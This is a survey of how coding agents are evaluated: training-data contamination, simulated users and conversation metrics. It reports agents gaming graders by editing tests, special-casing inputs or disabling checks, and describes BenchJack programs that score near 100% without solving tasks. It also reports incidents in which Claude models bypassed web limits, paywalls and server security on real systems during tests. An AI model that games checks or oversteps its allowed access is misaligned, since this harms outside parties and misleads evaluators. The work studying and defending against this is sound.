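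A model can pass an unfair test from memory as well as by retrieving a fix. The tests for another Django task require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, compared tasks that models had probably seen with tasks they probably hadn't. They gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic only a project's name and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of SWE-bench Verified without seeing any code. That figure means little alone, because some issues mention the file, and anyone who knows Django well can guess where its login code is. The comparison with other issues is more informative:

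| Source of the issues | o3's accuracy | Accuracy when the issue doesn't mention the file |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% | 63% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Other popular Python projects | 55% | 47% |

The paper's summary gives 53% as the highest accuracy on other projects, slightly below the values in its chart. o3 did 17 points worse on newer issues from the same projects, but it should have done about as well on them if it had relied only on knowing the projects. Some of that drop may have another cause, such as files that the developers created after the model's training.

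Liang and colleagues also showed models the code just before the lines that the reference patch changes and asked them to continue it. The models exactly matched at least one of the changes in 11.7% (o3-mini) to 31.6% (Claude 4 Opus) of tasks. This evidence is weaker because two programmers can easily write the same one-line fix and because the researchers ran the test only on SWE-bench Verified.

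*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many points memory adds to a score by disguising the repositories. Its software renames the project's own files, classes and functions, so that `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. It also rewords the issue, reorders the code and rewrites the code near the bug without fixing it. On SWE-bench Verified, the full disguise lowered the pass@1 of four models by 6.0 to 14.4 points, and renaming had the largest effect.

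Scores might have dropped because disguised repositories are harder to work in, so the researchers repeated the experiment on tasks that were newer than the models. The agents again took more steps, but their pass@1 held steady, so familiarity is the most likely explanation for the drop on the old tasks. Familiarity does help someone who uses an agent on Django, but a score that depends on it is misleading for a company whose code no model has seen.

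The drop is modest considering how much the models remembered. In a preliminary test, Chen, Yang and colleagues found clear signs of leakage in more than 65% of tasks for every model, and recall of the patch or tests in more than 18%. Much of what a model remembers may only spare it from searching for the relevant code. That search accounted for over 80% of the extra actions in the disguised repositories, and a capable agent can often do it without help.

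### Satisfying the grader

Hamin and Edelman (2025), of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), call it cheating when a model exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how its designers implemented it. Their definition covers both gaming the grader and looking up the answer during the test, as Cursor caught Opus 4.8 Max doing. An agent can look up an answer even when the task is newer than the model.

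CAISI searched its old evaluation records for both. Agents gamed the grader in 0.2% of runs on SWE-bench Verified. All of these runs were by o4-mini, which passed 5 of 498 tasks this way. In one task, the program wrongly stopped at a built-in check, and o4-mini disabled the check instead of fixing the cause. The rate was 4.8% on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, where agents knocked the target server offline without using the vulnerability the task was about. These are minimum rates, because the search may have missed cases. CAISI also found that failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. For example, several models edited the test files, which had no effect because the grader restores those files before running them.

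Agents have less reason to cheat when they can solve the task honestly, so *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes honest success impossible by changing the tests to contradict the instruction. If the instruction asks for a function that recognises prime numbers, the altered test might require it to report that 7 is not prime. A correct function fails, so an agent that passes must have taken a shortcut. The prompt tells agents to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if the tests are wrong.

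GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which the researchers had changed one expected value. When they instead added a test that contradicted an existing one, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. Some agents passed by editing the tests, and others by writing code that treated the tested inputs as special cases. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the short, self-contained LiveCodeBench problems with one changed value.

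These percentages measure how often agents cheat when they have no honest way to pass, not how much of an ordinary score comes from cheating. The agents could also read and edit the tests, and had up to ten submissions. The instruction to stop mostly answers the objection that developers often trust the tests when tests and description disagree, but the wording of the prompt clearly matters. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under the strictest. On SWE-bench, a similar change lowered it only from 66% to 54%. All of these models date from 2025, and current ones may behave differently.

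Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, tested the benchmarks instead of the agents. Their tool, BenchJack, has a coding agent study how a benchmark grades submissions, search for eight kinds of flaw, and build a program that scores as high as possible without solving any tasks. The program may use only the information and actions available to a model in an official run. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks, and its programs scored close to 100% on nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. In six of the ten, the main weakness was that the agent shared an environment with the grader, or that the grader relied on output that the agent's code could alter.

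BenchJack's scores show how much an agent could gain by cheating, not how often agents try. Wang, Li and colleagues cite METR, a nonprofit evaluator, which saw o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet game the grader in more than 30% of runs. CAISI's 0.2% rate also includes runs by o3. The difference probably reflects the tasks and the access that agents had at least as much as the models, so the rate on one benchmark is a poor guide to the rate on another.

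### What the defences cost

Hiding the tests from agents, as SWE-bench does, cut successful cheating to nearly zero in ImpossibleBench. It also lowered scores on the original tasks, because agents could no longer check their work against the tests. Making the tests read-only restored those scores and stopped agents from editing the tests, but not from writing special cases to pass them. ImpossibleBench also let agents stop and ask for a human. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while slightly lowering scores on the original tasks. It helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

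Hidden tests don't help if the agent's code can interfere with the grader. SWE-bench Verified hides its tests, and BenchJack still scored nearly 100% on it. An isolated grader runs where the agent cannot change anything and does not rely on the agent's code to report the result. Isolation is hard to add later. Wang, Li and colleagues had a coding agent repair each benchmark, then ran BenchJack again. The original attacks mostly stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones, and the share of vulnerable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Three rounds of repairs brought that share below 10% on those four, and to zero on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable after their repairs. The designers of benchmarks like these would have to rebuild the way the tests run.

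The main defence against agents remembering solutions from training is to use new tasks. SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench keep adding recent issues, so evaluators can choose ones that appeared after a model's release. Chen, Yang and colleagues object that such benchmarks are small and cover a limited range of issues. The tasks also stop being new once the next model trains on them, and scores from different months may come from different tasks. Disguising old tasks keeps the set fixed, but the runs cost more, and researchers must check that each disguised repository still contains the same bug.

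Designers can also keep expert-written tasks private, as OpenAI recommends, but outsiders then can't audit them, as OpenAI did with SWE-Bench Pro. For public tasks, OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings, unique pieces of text that let AI companies find benchmark files and leave them out of training. NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, suggests sharing solutions only on request. It also encourages evaluators to publish their transcripts, but a transcript of a successful run contains a solution.

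New and private tasks don't stop an agent from gaming the grader, so evaluators still have to review the trajectories. CAISI had too many to read by hand. Its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that it gave language models a list of known ways to cheat on each benchmark, with examples of what to count and what to ignore. People then checked the successful cases. In ImpossibleBench, language model reviewers caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on the longer SWE-bench tasks.

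An agent that cheats can still score well after a reviewer catches it if the review counts for little of the score. In *ProjDevBench*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a code review by a language model because tests alone could not detect forbidden libraries or solutions that exploit weak tests. The review counts for 20% of the score, so a program that passes every test and fails the review completely would still get 80%.

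Restricting internet access makes it harder for agents to look up a fix. CAISI left the connection on so that agents could install packages, and o3 used it on two SWE-bench tasks to read a later version of the project. With the connection off, evaluators have to install every package in advance, and they no longer test how well an agent uses online documentation.

Live websites are a problem even when they don't contain the answer, because an agent's mistakes there can affect people outside the test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real site, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a fee or access token, and got around limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the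 impact of these cases minimal.

Cybersecurity tests have done more harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs at the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately enabled internet access. In four other incidents, Claude models broke into real systems after an evaluation partner mistakenly gave them internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company has since built that blocks attempts to escape a test environment as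 they happen.

Access to live sites can also distort the score. Suppose a website charges for the data a task asks for, and the grader checks only whether the agent obtained it. An agent that bypasses the payment page would pass, and one that stops there would fail.

Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. The company also thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the cases, according to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report (2026). ImpossibleBench results suggest that clearer wording would help, but not enough to replace the technical limits, because GPT-5 cheated on more than half of the contradictory SWE-bench tasks even under the strict prompt.

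## How is a simulated user built?

In the tests described so far, the agent receives one written instruction and works alone until it submits a patch. But developers often make a rough request, look at the result and reply, so testing this kind of work requires someone to write the replies. Hiring developers for every run would be expensive, and they would not behave the same way twice. There are recordings of thousands of real sessions, but a recording cannot simply replace the user.

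A simulated user has to write new messages that pursue what the original developer wanted, because the developer wrote each recorded message in response to what the agent in that session had just done. Suppose that in a recorded session on the date bug, the agent edits the page template and the developer replies, "The template is fine, look at the time zone." If a new agent goes straight to the time zone, this reply makes no sense. If the new agent also renames a column in the exported file, the recording contains no complaint about that, because the old agent never did it.

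Simulated users are older than language models. In 2007, researchers in spoken dialogue systems built simulated callers with a goal, such as finding a bar in the centre of town, and an agenda of things still to say, which changed after every reply from the system. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) cites this work as an inspiration for its simulator. τ-bench replaced the hand-written rules with a language model, whose prompt describes the customer and what that customer wants. A customer who wants to exchange a keyboard knows this from the start, but developers often find out what they want by looking at a first version, so a simulator for coding also needs to model when and why a user speaks up.

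### What recorded sessions show

Much of the evidence on when users speak up comes from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of real coding sessions. Its contributors use a tool from Entire.io that logs each session and links it to the code they later commit. By September 2026 the collection held almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 user prompts from more than 700 public repositories.

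In the sessions with Claude Code, about 69% of the total, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back against its output in another 45.7%. Pushback includes corrections ("you changed the wrong file"), rejections ("undo that") and reports that something still fails. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns.

The 45.7% includes cases where the user changed the requirements halfway through, so it is not the agent's error rate. The labels also came from a language model, which agreed with two researchers' labels on 79 of 100 prompts about whether the user was pushing back. The true share could differ noticeably from 46%, but a simulated user who accepts everything would clearly be unrealistic.

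Baumann and colleagues also sorted the sessions by *persona*, the user's pattern of behaviour. The most common persona, the expert nitpicker, keeps one goal and corrects the details. The vague requester leaves most decisions to the agent, and the mind changer switches goals midway. Brehme uses these three personas as roles in SWE-DIVE, and *SWE-Journey* (2026) derives four personas of its own from real interactions.

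The contributors are early adopters who work on public code, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository. The tool saves a session's log only when the developer commits something, so the collection lacks sessions that developers gave up on entirely. Users simulated from this collection are probably more patient than developers in general.

### Revealing requirements one at a time

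Raghavendra and colleagues built the tasks for SWE-INTERACT from existing benchmarks, choosing 75 with long, layered instructions: 25 each from SWE-Bench Pro, DeepSWE and a set of refactoring tasks. Only the simulated user has the instruction, so the agent has to find out what it contains. The hidden tests are the same as in the original tasks.

Every task has the same kind of user, modelled on the expert nitpickers in SWE-chat who let the agent write nearly all the code. The prompt describes a busy colleague who writes short, casual messages. A conversation proceeds as follows:

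1. The simulated user opens with a brief, vague request and approves almost any reasonable plan.
2. When the agent reports that it has finished a version, the simulator receives a snapshot of the changes. It can search and read the files in the agent's workspace, but it cannot edit them or run tests.
3. It picks one visible thing that differs from the instruction, such as a missing setting or a function with the wrong name, and states exactly what it wants.
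4. It repeats this until every visible requirement is in the code or has come up in conversation, then approves the work.

The simulator lets the agent decide anything the instruction doesn't specify. On the date bug, it might begin by saying that the export's dates need fixing. It would wait until it had seen a working fix to mention that the file must also name the customer's time zone.

The disclosure rules make a large difference. Raghavendra and colleagues also tried a neutral simulator with the same task but no persona. In one example, it disclosed the full specification in its opening message and approved the first implementation. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the coding agent, conversations averaged 3.6 exchanges with the neutral simulator and 6.9 with the nitpicker.

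This design depends on the agent to keep the conversation going. Kimi K2.6 usually submitted its work after the first correction, so it never received the remaining requirements. This failure fairly counts against the agent, which is supposed to continue until the user is satisfied. In other cases the simulator was at fault. About 12% of the labels given to the causes of failed runs were for requirements that the simulated user had never mentioned. In one run, the simulated user asked for a function that takes a web address and a list of allowed hosts. The hidden tests also called the function with the address alone, so the patch failed.

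### Waiting for the right moment

For SWE-Together, Wu and colleagues at Meta started from recorded sessions and kept the few that they could turn into repeatable tasks.

| Source | Recorded sessions | Final tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DataClaw, community contributions | 2,228 | 29 |
| Pi-staging | 2,397 | 23 |
| Hyperswitch, a payments project | 784 | 9 |
| SWE-chat | 5,851 | 48 |
| Total | 11,260 | 109 |

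A rule-based filter keeps sessions with several real user messages, code changes and an identifiable public repository. It drops sessions where the developer wrote most of the final change. A language model then rejects sessions whose main result depends on something outside the repository, such as a live service or private credentials. Finally, an agent in a sandbox restores the repository to a fixed commit, finds the commands that set up and test the project, and writes the checks and the simulator's prompt. Fewer than 1% of the sessions remain. They have clear goals and results that can be checked locally, so the benchmark provides little evidence about open-ended work.

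The simulator's prompt describes what the original developer wanted and when each follow-up message makes sense. After every turn by the agent, the simulator receives a summary of what the agent did, what it wrote and which files it changed, along with a record of its own earlier decisions. It then chooses one of five actions: stay silent, ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement, or ask the agent to check something external. By default it stays silent, in which case the agent gets a neutral prompt to continue and the recorded follow-up remains available for later.

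In the recording of the date bug, the developer's remark about the template would be paired with a condition for sending it, such as "the agent blames the template". If a new agent investigates the time zone without blaming the template, the simulator doesn't send the remark. If the developer later asked for a test with an evening invoice, the simulator would send that request once the new agent had fixed the dates.

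This solves the problem of replies that no longer fit, but the simulator still has no message about mistakes the old agent never made, such as renaming a column, because it keeps the original requests and their order. It also sends messages only between turns, whereas the users in SWE-chat sometimes stopped an agent while it was working.

### Separating the facts from the manner

UserSWE, by Wu and colleagues at Tencent, treats what the user may say and how the user says it as two separate problems.

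An *information pool* lists what the simulated user may say. The researchers prepare this file for each task and freeze it before any agent runs. For the date bug, it would contain a clear symptom (exported dates are a day early), a vague one (the export looks off), a correct idea about the cause (the code converts the time zone twice) and a wrong one (the error is in the template). Of the 72 tasks, 22 combine two linked bugs, and their pools contain the same four kinds of statement for the second bug.

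After each turn, the simulator picks one thing to say, following a fixed order of priority. If the agent asked a direct question, the simulator answers it. Otherwise it reports the most serious failure a user would notice, then any important requirement the patch doesn't yet cover, then lesser edge cases. The test results show which of these problems remain.

How the user says it depends on the persona. The symptom can be clear or vague, and the user can offer no cause, a correct one, an off-target one or a wrong one, which makes eight combinations. Four of them would open the conversation about the date bug like this:

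| Persona | Opening message | Response when the agent disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, correct cause | Exported dates are one day early. Timezone converted twice? | Gives way to a better explanation |
| Vague, no cause | The export looks off. | Keeps to the symptoms and answers questions |
| Clear, off-target cause | Exported dates are one day early. Maybe the template? | Drops the idea after a reasoned objection |
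| Clear, wrong cause | Exported dates are one day early. Timezone is fine, it is the template. | Gives way only to a test, a reproduction or the code itself |

When the user is clear and correct, the agent can go almost directly to the duplicate conversion. When the user is vague, the agent does better to ask what looks wrong. The mistaken user tests whether the agent checks the template, finds no fault and shows the user the evidence, or just obeys and edits a file that was fine.

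Real users also change their manner during a session. To capture this, Wu and colleagues had a language model label the user's turns in 20,859 sessions with a commercial coding assistant, and used the 13,530 sessions in which the code changed. In about 53% of these, the user opened by describing a clear symptom and no cause, in 23% a vague symptom and no cause, in 19% a clear symptom and a correct cause, and in fewer than 3% a mistaken cause. The researchers read ten sessions in each category and agreed with the label every time. This supports the labels, but the sample was small.

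From the same sessions they calculated how often each persona follows another. If $c_t$ is the persona at turn $t$, the software draws a whole chain for each task:

$$c_1 \sim \pi, \qquad c_{t+1} \sim T^{(c_1)}(c_t,\cdot).$$

Here $\pi$ gives the probabilities of the eight opening personas. Each opening persona $c_1$ has its own table of transition probabilities, $T^{(c_1)}$, for sessions that opened with it. The row for $c_t$ gives the probability of each persona at the next turn. The user usually moves towards a clear symptom with either no cause or a correct one. The personas are drawn before any agent runs, so every agent gets the same chain. Of the 72 tasks, 55 (76%) open with a clear symptom, close to the 75% share in the sessions.

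The simulated user's behaviour depends on the agent's replies as well as the chain. If the agent gives a good argument against an off-target idea, the simulator drops the idea for the rest of the conversation. If the agent never argues, the simulator raises the idea again whenever the chain selects it.

### Keeping track of what the user wants

In SWE-WhatIf, Kim and colleagues also begin with recorded sessions, but they model what the developer wanted instead of keeping a list of the developer's messages. The model is made up of *intents*, each of which is one outcome or piece of information the developer wanted. Each intent has *criteria* for satisfying it and may have *conditions* that would lead the developer to raise it or drop it. One language-model agent drafts the model from the recording, another looks for faults and a third corrects them, at a cost of about $3 per session. A typical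 session in their set of 89 has six user messages, which become five intents with ten criteria in total.

During a replay, every intent has a state. It is *blocked* until its conditions hold, *open* once the user can mention it, and *raised* after the user mentions it. It is *dropped* if it no longer applies, and *abandoned* if the agent makes no progress on it for four turns. The software separately records which of the intent's criteria the agent's work meets, and the intent is satisfied when the work meets them all.

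After each agent turn, a language model assesses the work against the criteria and conditions. Ordinary code then updates the states. Finally, a language model chooses which intents to express and writes the message in the developer's style, copying habits such as message length and punctuation.

One recorded developer wanted a command to print its help text when someone gave it an argument without the necessary option. The developer also wanted the change on a new branch, then a review, and then a short explanatory hint that the review had suggested. When a new agent attempted the work, the states changed as follows:

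| After agent turn | Patch | New branch | Review | Hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Raised | Open | Blocked | Blocked |
| 1 | Raised, one of two criteria met | Open | Blocked | Blocked |
| 2 | Satisfied | Open | Raised | Blocked |
| 3 | Satisfied | Open | Raised | Blocked |
| 5 (end) | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied | Blocked |

The new agent's first patch also printed the help text when the option was present, so the simulated user asked it to fix that. Once the patch was correct, the review could go ahead. The agent could not run the review command from the recording, so the simulated user asked it to review the changes itself. The agent approved the patch without suggesting a hint, and the simulated user never asked for one. In another replay, the same agent did suggest the hint in its review, and the simulated user then asked for it.

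SWE-WhatIf can therefore object to mistakes that are not in the recording. If the developer with the date bug had asked the old agent to leave the rest of the file alone, that request would be a criterion, and renaming a column would violate it. If nothing in the recording bears on column names, the simulator ignores the change. It also assumes that the developer was content with anything they did not object to, which may be wrong if they were in a hurry.

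### How much freedom to give the simulator

Every design has to balance the risk of irrelevant replies against the risk of helping some agents more than others. A fixed script treats all agents alike, but its replies often don't fit the conversation. If the simulator can improvise, its replies are sensible, but it may give one agent a helpful hint that another never receives, and their scores then partly measure luck.

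| Simulator | Same for every agent | Depends on the agent's work |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-INTERACT | Requirements, tone, rules of disclosure | Which requirement comes next, and how many come up |
| SWE-Together | Original requests, their order and conditions | When and whether each request is sent, and its wording |
| UserSWE | Opening message, information pool, persona chain | Which item comes next, its wording, how long a mistaken idea lasts |
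| SWE-WhatIf | Intents, criteria, conditions, style | Which intents open, and which faults the user mentions |

Some of the variation in the last column is desirable. An agent that finds the duplicate conversion at once needs no correction, and correcting it anyway to make all conversations the same length would make no sense. For a fair comparison, two agents that do the same thing should get much the same reply.

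A detailed prompt does not fully determine how a simulated user behaves. Raghavendra and colleagues ran their simulated user on two language models with identical instructions. With GPT-5.5 as the coding agent, conversations averaged 7 exchanges when Claude Opus 4.7 played the user and 13 when GPT-5.5 did. Claude Opus 4.7 inspected the agent's workspace 24 times as the user, compared with 120 times for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7 also tended to reveal requirements in groups, while GPT-5.5 kept closer to the rule of revealing one at a time. Maintainers who replace a benchmark's simulator model therefore change the test, even if they keep the same prompt.

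SWE-Together checks for the same problem with a measure called Intent Coverage, which gives 70% of its weight to how completely the simulator conveyed the original developer's requests and 30% to how well it kept within them. Average scores ranged only from 0.68 to 0.72 across seven coding agents, so on average no agent had a very different simulated user, though there could still be differences on individual tasks. The scores also show that the simulator never conveyed some requests, perhaps in part because an agent had already done the work unasked.

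Kim and colleagues compared the typical errors of several simulator designs by replaying 89 sessions and having a language model label the simulated user's turns. In 96% of replays, SWE-Together's simulator let the agent continue at least once where the real developer had stepped in, mostly because no scripted message fitted. In 70%, SWE-INTERACT's simulator asked for work the real developer had never requested. A simulator given a plain prompt with a list of goals asked for things too early in 78% of replays. SWE-WhatIf made fewer of these errors but still asked for extra work in 52%.

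The comparison somewhat favours SWE-WhatIf because its designers ran the test, removed the SWE-INTERACT simulator's ability to inspect files, and replaced its benchmark requirements with their own lists of intents. The pattern still fits how each simulator works. The more closely a simulator follows a script, the more often it fails to give a useful reply.

### Keeping the solution out of the conversation

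A simulated user can also help too much. If it has seen the reference patch, it may describe the fix, so the agent passes without finding the bug. SWE-DIVE gives the simulator the reference solution, which lets it judge the agent's progress. Brehme adds a second model that checks each message before the agent sees it and returns it for rewriting if it strays from the task, doesn't suit the role or is hard to follow. A message that named the faulty line could still pass all three checks.

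SWE-INTERACT runs the simulated user in a separate container, so the agent can send it messages but cannot read its instructions. The prompt tells the simulated user not to invent details, and it has no access to the hidden tests. The drawback of withholding the tests is that the simulated user may approve a patch that fails them, as a real developer might.

The UserSWE pipeline reads the reference patch to establish which cause is correct, so the researchers had to keep details of the patch out of the conversation. A program searches each information pool for names that the patch introduces, and the researchers reject any task whose pool they cannot clean. People also read simulated messages before the agent received them, which took about 50 hours. When a message revealed too much, they changed the rule, prompt or pool behind it and generated the message again. During the evaluation, a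 second model reviews every message. In one case it removed details of the grading and left only the remark that a saved name still began with "Mr."

A leak is harder to prevent when it comes from the simulated user complaining at all. UserSWE's simulator uses the hidden test results to decide what to say, and the session ends once all the tests pass, so the agent can infer from any further complaint that at least one test still fails. A developer who tries the program gives similar information, but may miss an error that the tests catch.

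SWE-WhatIf instead lets its intents mention a function or file only if the developer named it, the opening request gave it or the repository already contained it, so they can't use names that the old agent invented. The reviewing agent also looks for criteria that would penalise an equally good approach.

These restrictions can conflict with hidden tests that call a function by a name found only in the reference patch. UserSWE's simulated user may not reveal that name, so the benchmark needs a procedure for accepting correct code that uses a different name. In SWE-INTERACT, the simulated user can state the name if it is in the original instruction. The agent is then less likely to fail for an arbitrary reason, but it has one less design decision to make.

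## What do conversations show that single requests do not?

A single-request test produces one verdict per task. A conversation also shows how many turns the agent needed, how often the user had to correct it, and whether it broke something that already worked while handling a later request.

### Counting turns and corrections

UserSWE combines success and speed in one number, the *length-discounted pass rate*. If K is the limit on turns and k is the number of turns the agent used, a task scores

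$$\frac{K+1-k}{K}$$

when all the tests pass within the limit, and 0 otherwise. The limit is five turns for a task with one bug and eight for a task with two. An agent that fixes the date bug on turn 2 of 5 scores (5 + 1 − 2)/5 = 0.8. A fix on turn 1 scores 1, and a fix on turn 5 scores 0.2. A turn without any change to the code counts as half, so an agent that first asks which dates are wrong and then fixes the bug has used 1.5 turns and scores 0.9.

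The formula reflects one view of what users want. An agent's score drops by 0.8 if it succeeds on turn 5 instead of turn 1, but by only another 0.2 if it fails. For a developer who minds failures much more than long conversations, the share of tasks solved is a better measure.

To measure the user's effort in SWE-Together, Wu and colleagues at Meta have a language model label every message from the simulated user. A *correction* states that the work is wrong or incomplete, and a *nudge* only hints at doubt. The measure, User Correction, is

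$$N_{\text{correction}} + 0.2\,N_{\text{nudge}}.$$

Suppose the user writes "The dates are still wrong", then "Are you sure it's the template?", and later "Evening invoices show the wrong day". Those are two corrections and one nudge, for a total of 2.2. If the user then asks for an extra test, the total doesn't change, because the new request isn't a complaint about the agent's work.

### Eleven agents on UserSWE

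Wu and colleagues at Tencent ran eleven agents on UserSWE's 72 tasks. These are the results for six of them:

| Agent | Solved after 1 turn | After 3 turns | After 8 turns | Discounted rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 66.7% | 80.6% | 0.640 (0.553–0.722) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9% | 62.5% | 76.4% | 0.593 (0.499–0.684) |
| Grok-4.6 | 18.1% | 58.3% | 80.6% | 0.569 (0.486–0.649) |
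| GPT-6-Astra | 12.5% | 55.6% | 81.9% | 0.561 (0.481–0.639) |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash | 18.1% | 51.4% | 76.4% | 0.537 (0.450–0.621) |
| Kimi-K3 | 18.1% | 36.1% | 56.9% | 0.391 (0.301–0.485) |

Claude Fable 5.1 leads after one turn, GPT-6-Astra leads after eight, and Claude Opus 5 has the best discounted rate. The first-turn scores look low partly because, in the 22 two-bug tasks, the simulated user mentions the second bug only after the agent has fixed the first. This limits the first-turn score to 69.4%.

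Claude Fable 5.1's early lead is consistent with its results on a separate set of 42 single-request tasks, where it solved 78.6% and the other three leading agents solved between 59.5% and 64.3%. Judged on single requests alone, it would have been the clear winner.

With only 72 tasks, the final order is much less certain. GPT-6-Astra solved 59 (81.9%), and Claude Opus 5 and Grok-4.6 each solved 58. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 55, but it refused some tasks, which count as failures. Wu and colleagues compared all 55 pairs of agents task by task, correcting for the number of comparisons. The final success rate and the first-turn rate each showed a significant difference in only five pairs, while the discounted rate showed one in 17.

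Claude Opus 5's interval for the discounted rate lies entirely above those of the bottom four agents and overlaps those of the other six. A comparison on the same tasks can detect smaller differences, so overlapping intervals don't prove a tie. But the data mainly distinguish strong agents from weak ones and don't establish which of the four leaders is best at any given number of turns. The change between the first turn and the last is more convincing than either ranking. Claude Fable 5.1 was 14 tasks ahead of GPT-6-Astra after one turn and four behind after eight.

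Longer conversations also change the price comparison. DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash and Claude Fable 5.1 both ended at 76.4%, but DeepSeek cost an average of 4.3 yuan per task and Claude cost 710.5. DeepSeek needed more turns to reach that result, so the user's extra time offsets part of the saving.

### Do stronger agents need less correction?

SWE-Together tests seven models twice on each of its 109 tasks, all in the OpenCode harness. A run counts as a success if an LLM judge scores the final code at least 0.85 out of 1.

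| Model | Pass@1 | Pass^2 | User Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 52% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 48% | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 46% | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 42% | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 35% | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 29% | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 26% | 2.17 |

Where a task has a patch from the original developers, that patch passes about 78% of the time. Some of the failures occur because a patch cannot meet certain goals, such as explaining the change to the user. The best model scores about 15 points below these patches.

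The correlation between pass@1 and User Correction is −0.92, which Wu and colleagues take as evidence that stronger models need less steering. But it rests on only seven points, which is few for such a claim, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.54 to −0.99. The best and worst models also account for much of the correlation. Without them, it weakens to about −0.6 when calculated from the published averages. Both GLM models solved fewer tasks than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 but needed slightly fewer corrections.

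Some correlation is also built into the method, because the simulated user complains when the work is wrong, and wrong work fails. User Correction is more useful for comparing agents with similar success rates. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are four points apart on pass@1, but the user had to correct DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 14% more. The comparison still misses mistakes for which the simulator has no message.

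### How much the user's answers are worth

*Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) measures how much agents gain from talking to the user. It replaces each issue in SWE-bench Verified with a short opening query that omits details needed for the fix. The simulated user knows the full issue, but not the solution or the tests.

In a sample of 50 tasks, the user was removed after the opening query, and any question the agent asked got the reply that the user was unavailable. GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 68% to 40%, GPT-5's from 58% to 44%, Devstral 2 Small's from 42% to 32%, and Qwen 3 Coder's from 38% to 26%. The user's answers clearly helped a lot, though with 50 tasks the size of each drop is uncertain.

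Agents often failed to ask for this information. In the ordinary OpenHands harness, GPT-5 solved 47.5% of all 500 tasks and GPT-5-mini solved 34.3%. King and Flanigan then prompted the agents to list what they needed to know, mark the gaps and ask about them. With these prompts, GPT-5 solved 58.0% at about $0.86 per task, and GPT-5-mini solved 58.8% at about $0.24. Much of GPT-5's earlier advantage had come from coping better without the missing information.

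Asking more questions does not always help. For one simple fix, GPT-5 sent a long list of questions and the user answered only two. GPT-5 never returned to its unanswered question about improper inputs, and its patch ignored such inputs, although the user wanted them to raise an error. A concrete proposal can draw out a requirement that the user had not thought to mention. In another task, the prompted agent suggested converting any collection of values to a set, and the user replied that the function should raise an error instead. A less thorough agent had missed this requirement.

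### Does the agent ask before it acts?

If a developer writes only "fix the export", an agent may confidently patch the wrong problem. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this risk by giving the agent three different starting points: the full issue, a short summary with nobody to ask, or the same summary and a simulated user who had the full issue. In the third condition, the prompt required the agent to ask questions, because the models rarely did so otherwise.

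Every model did better with answers than without them, but none did as well as with the full issue. With answers, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with the full issue, compared with 59% for Deepseek-v2 and 54% for Llama 3.1 70B.

In a second experiment, agents could choose whether to ask questions. Each agent received either the full issue or the summary, and a good agent would ask only when it received the summary.

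| Model and prompt | Failed to ask about a summary | Asked about a full issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, told it may ask | 44% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, told that asking is critical | 18% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, told that asking is critical | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder, either prompt | 100% | 0% |

Llama would rank first on a test that counted only missed questions, even though it asked about almost everything. Knowing when to ask is evidently a separate ability from knowing what to ask. Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions when it had the choice, but in the other experiment, where it had to ask, its questions drew out more information than any other model's. It averaged six questions per task, compared with four for Claude Sonnet 4.

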